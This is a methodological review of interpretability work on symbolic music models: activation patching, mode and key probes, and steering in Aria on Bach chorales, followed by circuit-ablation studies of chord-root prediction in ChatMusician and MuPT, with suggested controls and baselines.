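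Each patched continuation was scored by its first note. The note was a success if it belonged only to the chord that follows the edited prompt, and a failure if it belonged only to the chord that follows the original. Any other first note was ignored. For example, if the original prompt leads to A major (A, C♯, E) and the edited prompt to F♯ minor (F♯, A, C♯), only F♯ is a success and only E is a failure. If both prompts lead to A major, no first note can count either way. The score therefore measures the effect on only some continuations.

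The patch shows that, from about layer 6, the last position holds information about the lowered note that influences what Aria writes next. Silberschein and colleagues concluded that harmonic computation develops from the middle layers onward, but this information could be as simple as "there was a G". A useful control would be to make a semitone change that hardly affects the harmony, such as altering a passing note between two chords. If that change also started to influence the next note at layer 6, the layer would be where information about recent notes in general reaches the last position.

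### What the mode and key probes detected

Silberschein and colleagues probed the activation at the last token of each bar, which gave 3,176 samples. They labelled every bar with the mode and key of the whole chorale. Mode was easiest to decode at layers 8 and 9, with 82.1% accuracy. Accuracy for the 18 keys stayed low until about layer 10 and reached 65.5% by layer 15. They interpreted this as a hierarchy in which Aria first establishes whether the music is major or minor and then identifies the tonal centre.

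The mode score needs a better baseline than the 50% they used. They noted that the classes might be uneven but did not give the majority share. If the bars divided like the cadences, 184 major to 91 minor, always answering "major" would score 67%, and the probe's 82.1% would be less than halfway from there to a perfect score. The 3,176 samples also provide far fewer independent labels, because all the bars of a chorale have the same label.

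They did not report a control task. One control would split the 18 keys at random into two groups of nine and train a probe to tell the groups apart. A high score would mean that a probe could recognise each key and memorise its group, which would also be enough to decode mode. Such memorisation is unlikely to explain the mode result at layers 8 and 9, where the key probe did poorly. A stricter test would train the mode probe on some tonal centres and test it on the others. It should be easy to run on Aria, because Bradshaw and colleagues randomly transposed its training pieces by up to five semitones in either direction, so transposed chorales should not be unusual input.

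The late rise in key accuracy may have a simpler cause than a hierarchy. In the last layers, the activation has to provide a score for every possible next token, and after the last note of a bar the next token usually specifies a pitch. A layer that favours A, B, C♯, D, E, F♯ and G♯ as the next note reveals the key signature even if Aria doesn't represent the key in any other way. The key probe might therefore be decoding Aria's prediction of the next note. One could check this by training a key probe only on Aria's output probabilities for the twelve pitch classes.

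A second baseline should use the prompt alone. For a model that reads notes, counting how often each pitch class has occurred so far takes only a few lines of code, and a linear probe on these twelve counts would serve the same purpose as chroma does for audio. Silberschein and colleagues did not report this baseline, so it remains unclear how much of the 65.5% a probe could reach from note counts alone.

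### Relative and parallel keys

The key probe often confused a major key with its relative minor, which has the same seven notes, but seldom with its parallel minor, which has the same tonal centre. Silberschein and colleagues followed this up by training two more probes, one that treated relative keys as a single class and one that did the same for parallel keys.

The probes have different numbers of classes, so their raw accuracies are hard to compare. The last column therefore gives each probe's improvement over random guessing as a fraction of the maximum possible improvement.

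| Property | Classes | Guessing | Best accuracy | Progress from guessing to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2 | 50.0% | 82.1% | 64% |
| Key | 18 | 5.6% | 65.5% | 63% |
| Key signature (relative keys merged) | 9 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 81% |
| Tonal centre (parallel keys merged) | 12 | 8.3% | 65.3% | 62% |

The key-signature probe's advantage is too large to come from its higher guessing rate, but the two groupings also merge different numbers of keys. Merging relative keys pairs up all 18 classes, leaving 9. Merging parallel keys leaves 12, because only six pairs form and six keys remain on their own. If the probe had confused parallel keys as often as relative ones, merging the six parallel pairs should have recovered about two thirds as many errors as merging the nine relative pairs, raising accuracy to roughly 77%. Accuracy stayed at 65.3%, so the contrast between relative and parallel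 keys is probably real in these chorales.

Silberschein and colleagues attributed most of the key probe's errors to the similarity of relative keys. In their results, merging these keys raised accuracy by 17.9 points, which is only just over half of the original 34.5% error rate.

The labels may have caused some of these errors. A chorale in A major can have a phrase that closes in F♯ minor, and a probe that correctly identifies F♯ minor there is marked wrong. Passages in the parallel minor are much less common in chorales, so the labels would rarely cause confusion between parallel keys. Labels for the local key would remove this source of error. The Bach Chorales Melody–Harmony Corpus already has expert chord analyses by local key for 100 chorales.

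Silberschein and colleagues also noted that the arrangement of keys in Aria matches music theory. But simply counting pitch classes also places relative keys closer together than parallel ones, so this is weak evidence that Aria has learned tonal relationships beyond which notes occur together.

### Steering the cadence

Silberschein and colleagues took their steering directions from the probes. To move a chorale from A major to its parallel minor, for example, they used the probe weights for A minor minus those for A major. The table gives the steering strength α, as a fraction of the average activation length, that had the largest harmonic effect for each direction.

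| Steering direction | Layers | α | Where the cadences went |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81% to I |
| Major to minor, from the mode probe | 5–10 | 0.25 | I fell from 110 cases to 58, and no single chord replaced it |
| To the relative minor, from the key probe | 11–15 | 0.15 | 32% to vi |
| To the parallel minor, from the key probe | 11–15 | 0.10 | 57% to i |

If 110 cases are 81% of the total, there were about 136 cases. Mode steering lowered the share of I chords to about 43%. Steering towards the parallel minor at layer 12 alone had a similar effect to steering at all five layers, with 76 of 118 test cases shifting towards the target key.

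At first sight, the property with the higher probe accuracy gave the less specific control. But mode only looks better decoded because it has two classes. In the last column of the earlier table, mode and key are level, at 64% and 63%. Measured in bits, key is ahead. When a probe chooses among K equally frequent classes and has an error rate of *e*, the information it provides about the label is at least

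log₂ K − H(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). This gives at least 0.3 bits for mode, out of a possible 1, and at least 1.8 bits for key, out of a possible 4.2. The real classes are unlikely to be equally frequent, but the difference is large. Aria is therefore a poor example of accurate decoding failing to give control.

Mode steering also has a less specific target, as steering towards chord qualities did in MusicGen. Changing A major to A minor lowers C♯, F♯ and G♯, while changing C major to C minor lowers E, A and B. A single direction used for every chorale therefore can't specify which notes to lower.

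The parallel-minor direction also changes the mode, but for one known tonal centre. Its success suggests that Aria's mode can be controlled when the direction is specific to a tonal centre. The diffuse effect of mode steering is therefore weak evidence for Silberschein and colleagues' view that mode plays only a limited role in harmonic decisions.

The added vectors also differed in size and placement. Mode steering added 25% of the average activation length at each of six layers. If the directions at these layers were similar, the additions could build up to 1.5 times the average activation length, compared with 0.5 times for the parallel minor. An addition this large could stop cadences from reaching I by disrupting the model's computation in general. Choosing α for the strongest effect makes this more likely, because a disruptive value can reduce the number of I chords more than a moderate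 one. Silberschein and colleagues did not report a control with random vectors of the same length.

They checked the quality of the music after key steering by measuring its Fréchet Music Distance to real chorales. The distance was 80 without steering, 85 for the relative minor and 107 for the parallel minor. For comparison, Bach's fugues are 196 away from his chorales. The output therefore stayed fairly close to the chorale style, although the increase for the parallel minor is not negligible. They reported no distances for mode steering, where damage is the more serious concern.

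Silberschein and colleagues suggested that steering to the relative minor worked less well because relative keys lie close together in Aria's activations. But closeness should make steering easier, since the activations need to move less. More likely, a probe can't estimate the direction between two keys well when their activations overlap. Steering with the difference between the two keys' average activations would help to test this.

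Another possible explanation is that the key direction might directly raise the scores of certain next notes, since layers 11 to 15 are near the output. A major and A minor chords differ only in having C♯ or C, so favouring C over C♯ would be enough to turn I into i. Relative keys share all their notes, so favouring certain notes would be less effective at switching between them. Multiplying the steering vector by the linear map at the end of the network would show which notes the vector favours. If adding those preferences directly to the output scores changed the cadences just as much, the experiment would provide little evidence about how Aria represents key.

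Silberschein and colleagues trained their key probes at the ends of bars, but steering with the probes' weights worked best when they added the vector at every token. A direction found at one position may not carry over to others. In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) studied YuE2, a model that writes a melody in ABC notation before turning it into audio. Five musical styles were separable at every position they examined in the score, but the style directions and the components that contributed to them barely overlapped between positions. Aria's key direction seems to carry over better, but all of Silberschein and colleagues' results come from Bach's chorales, and they acknowledged that music with less predictable harmony might behave differently.

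### Removing connections from ChatMusician and MuPT

Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, studied cadences without a probe. They looked for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, in two models that write ABC notation. ChatMusician has 7 billion parameters and is an adapted language model, while MuPT has 190 million and was trained on music. Yu and Xia gave each model the opening of a piece, up to the quotation mark that begins the last chord symbol, and tested whether it predicted the root of that chord.

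The main test used 963 excerpts from folk tunes, 882 of them in major keys. Each excerpt starts with a chord on the tonic and ends with V followed by I. In A major, the chord symbols might be A, B minor and E, and the correct next letter is A.

Attention copies information from one position to another, and Yu and Xia treated each such transfer at each layer as an edge. If *y* is the vector at the receiving position and *a* is what attention adds to it from one source, the strength of the edge is

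max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − a‖₁),

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *y*. They divided these strengths by their total for each receiving position. An edge is strong if it accounts for a large part of the vector it feeds into, whether or not it affects the predicted chord.

An algorithm then built a separate circuit for each excerpt. It started at the last position and added the strongest incoming edge. The lower-layer edges into that edge's source then became candidates too, and the algorithm kept adding the strongest candidate until the circuit included every token. On average, the circuits contained 1.7% of the edges between different tokens in ChatMusician and 5.3% in MuPT.

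Yu and Xia removed all the edges in a circuit by setting their attention weights to zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen edges, five times per excerpt.

| | ChatMusician | MuPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that became wrong without the circuit | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| Excerpts where removing the circuit did more damage than removing random edges | 95.6% | 75.4% |
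| Average extra loss of margin, compared with random edges | 2.52 | 1.07 |

The margin is the correct root letter's score before the softmax minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. A drop of 2.52 in the margin divides the odds of the correct letter against that wrong letter by about 12, and a drop of 1.07 divides them by about 3. Removing random edges left the predictions almost unchanged.

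MuPT lost more of its correct predictions than ChatMusician, yet the circuit affected its margin less consistently. A prediction counts as wrong if any token in the vocabulary scores higher than the correct one, including tokens that can't be chord roots, whereas the margin compares only the letters A to G. MuPT may therefore have made some of its errors by not writing a chord symbol. That can't explain all of them, because accuracy also fell when Yu and Xia allowed only the twelve possible roots.

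### Are random edges a fair comparison?

The algorithm selects edges for their strength, so random edges will usually be much weaker. ChatMusician's circuits keep only 1.7% of the edges between tokens, but these edges and each position's contribution to itself make up about 25% of the total strength. Removing an equal number of random edges takes away far less of the receiving positions' normal input. Removing strong edges might also damage any prediction the model makes, whether or not it concerns harmony. Yu and Xia did not rescale the remaining attention weights, which increases this risk because the affected positions receive less input than usual.

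*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, measured edges the same way. It describes the method as convenient because it doesn't need pairs of nearly identical inputs, but prone to finding larger circuits with more generic components. In a music model, such components might handle the format of ABC notation.

Another result from Yu and Xia partly answers this concern. They divided each circuit's edges into five categories and removed an equal number from each, about 48 for ChatMusician and 43 for MuPT. They again measured the effect as the loss of margin compared with removing random edges.

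| Edges | Share of circuit, ChatMusician | Effect | Share of circuit, MuPT | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one chord symbol | 10.7% | 1.36 | 4.5% | 0.44 |
| Between chord symbols | 6.7% | 0.56 | 2.8% | 0.11 |
| From a chord symbol to other text | 8.2% | 0.57 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| From other text to a chord symbol | 16.3% | 0.09 | 19.8% | −0.13 |
| Outside chord symbols | 58.0% | −0.05 | 67.8% | 0.02 |

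The algorithm selected the edges in every category, yet those outside chord symbols did about as little damage as random ones. An edge can therefore belong to the circuit without being important for the chord root. This result is not conclusive, since the categories may still differ in average strength, but it suggests that the circuits are much larger than necessary. Edges with almost no effect in this test make up about three quarters of ChatMusician's circuits and more than four fifths of MuPT's.

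A fairer comparison would remove random edges with the same total strength, or the strongest edges outside the circuit. Yu and Xia could also check whether removing the circuit worsens predictions unrelated to harmony, such as the position of the next bar line.

Yu and colleagues used a stricter control in their work on YuE2. They steered songs towards one of five styles by adding vectors to selected components, then repeated this with the same number of random components and vectors of the same length. CLAP, the network that compares audio with text, matched 133 of 150 songs to the target style with the selected components and 34 with the random ones. Guessing would give 30, and asking for the style in the prompt gave 113. The size of the intervention can't explain the difference between the selected and random components, but the result concerns style rather than cadences.

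### Keys written in the input

ABC notation makes Yu and Xia's task easier than predicting a cadence from notes alone. The header of a piece in A major contains "K:A", and the first chord in each excerpt is built on the tonic. Because the correct answer is always the tonic, a model could get all 963 excerpts right by copying a letter from the header or the first chord symbol, without representing V or its tendency to resolve to I.

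The large effect of edges within chord symbols is compatible with copying, since a model must read a chord symbol's letter before copying it. Edges from other text to chord symbols, which would include a direct route from the header to the last quotation mark, had little effect. But each test removed only some of these edges, so the route from the header may often have remained. Adding excerpts in which V leads to a chord other than I, as in a deceptive cadence, would distinguish copying from prediction based on harmony.

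Yu and Xia also tested MuPT on 98 four-part chorale excerpts, in which the text includes the chord symbols and the notes of all four voices. Removing the circuit's edges from bass notes did less damage than removing random edges, although the bass often plays the root of the chord. They pointed out that the symbols already name every root, so MuPT has little need to infer the roots from the bass.

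A key probe on such a model could likewise succeed just by detecting a copy of the header. Deleting the header would prevent this, but it would also change the pitches that some letters represent. Under "K:A", the letters C, F and G stand for C♯, F♯ and G♯, but without a header they would normally be read as natural notes.

Researchers could instead give every piece the same neutral header, write all sharps and flats next to the notes, and remove the chord symbols. The key would then have to come from the notes, as it does in Aria. Relative keys allow a more direct test, because "K:A" and "K:F♯m" share a key signature, so swapping them leaves every pitch unchanged. If a probe's prediction switches from A major to F♯ minor when only the header changes, the probe is relying on the header.
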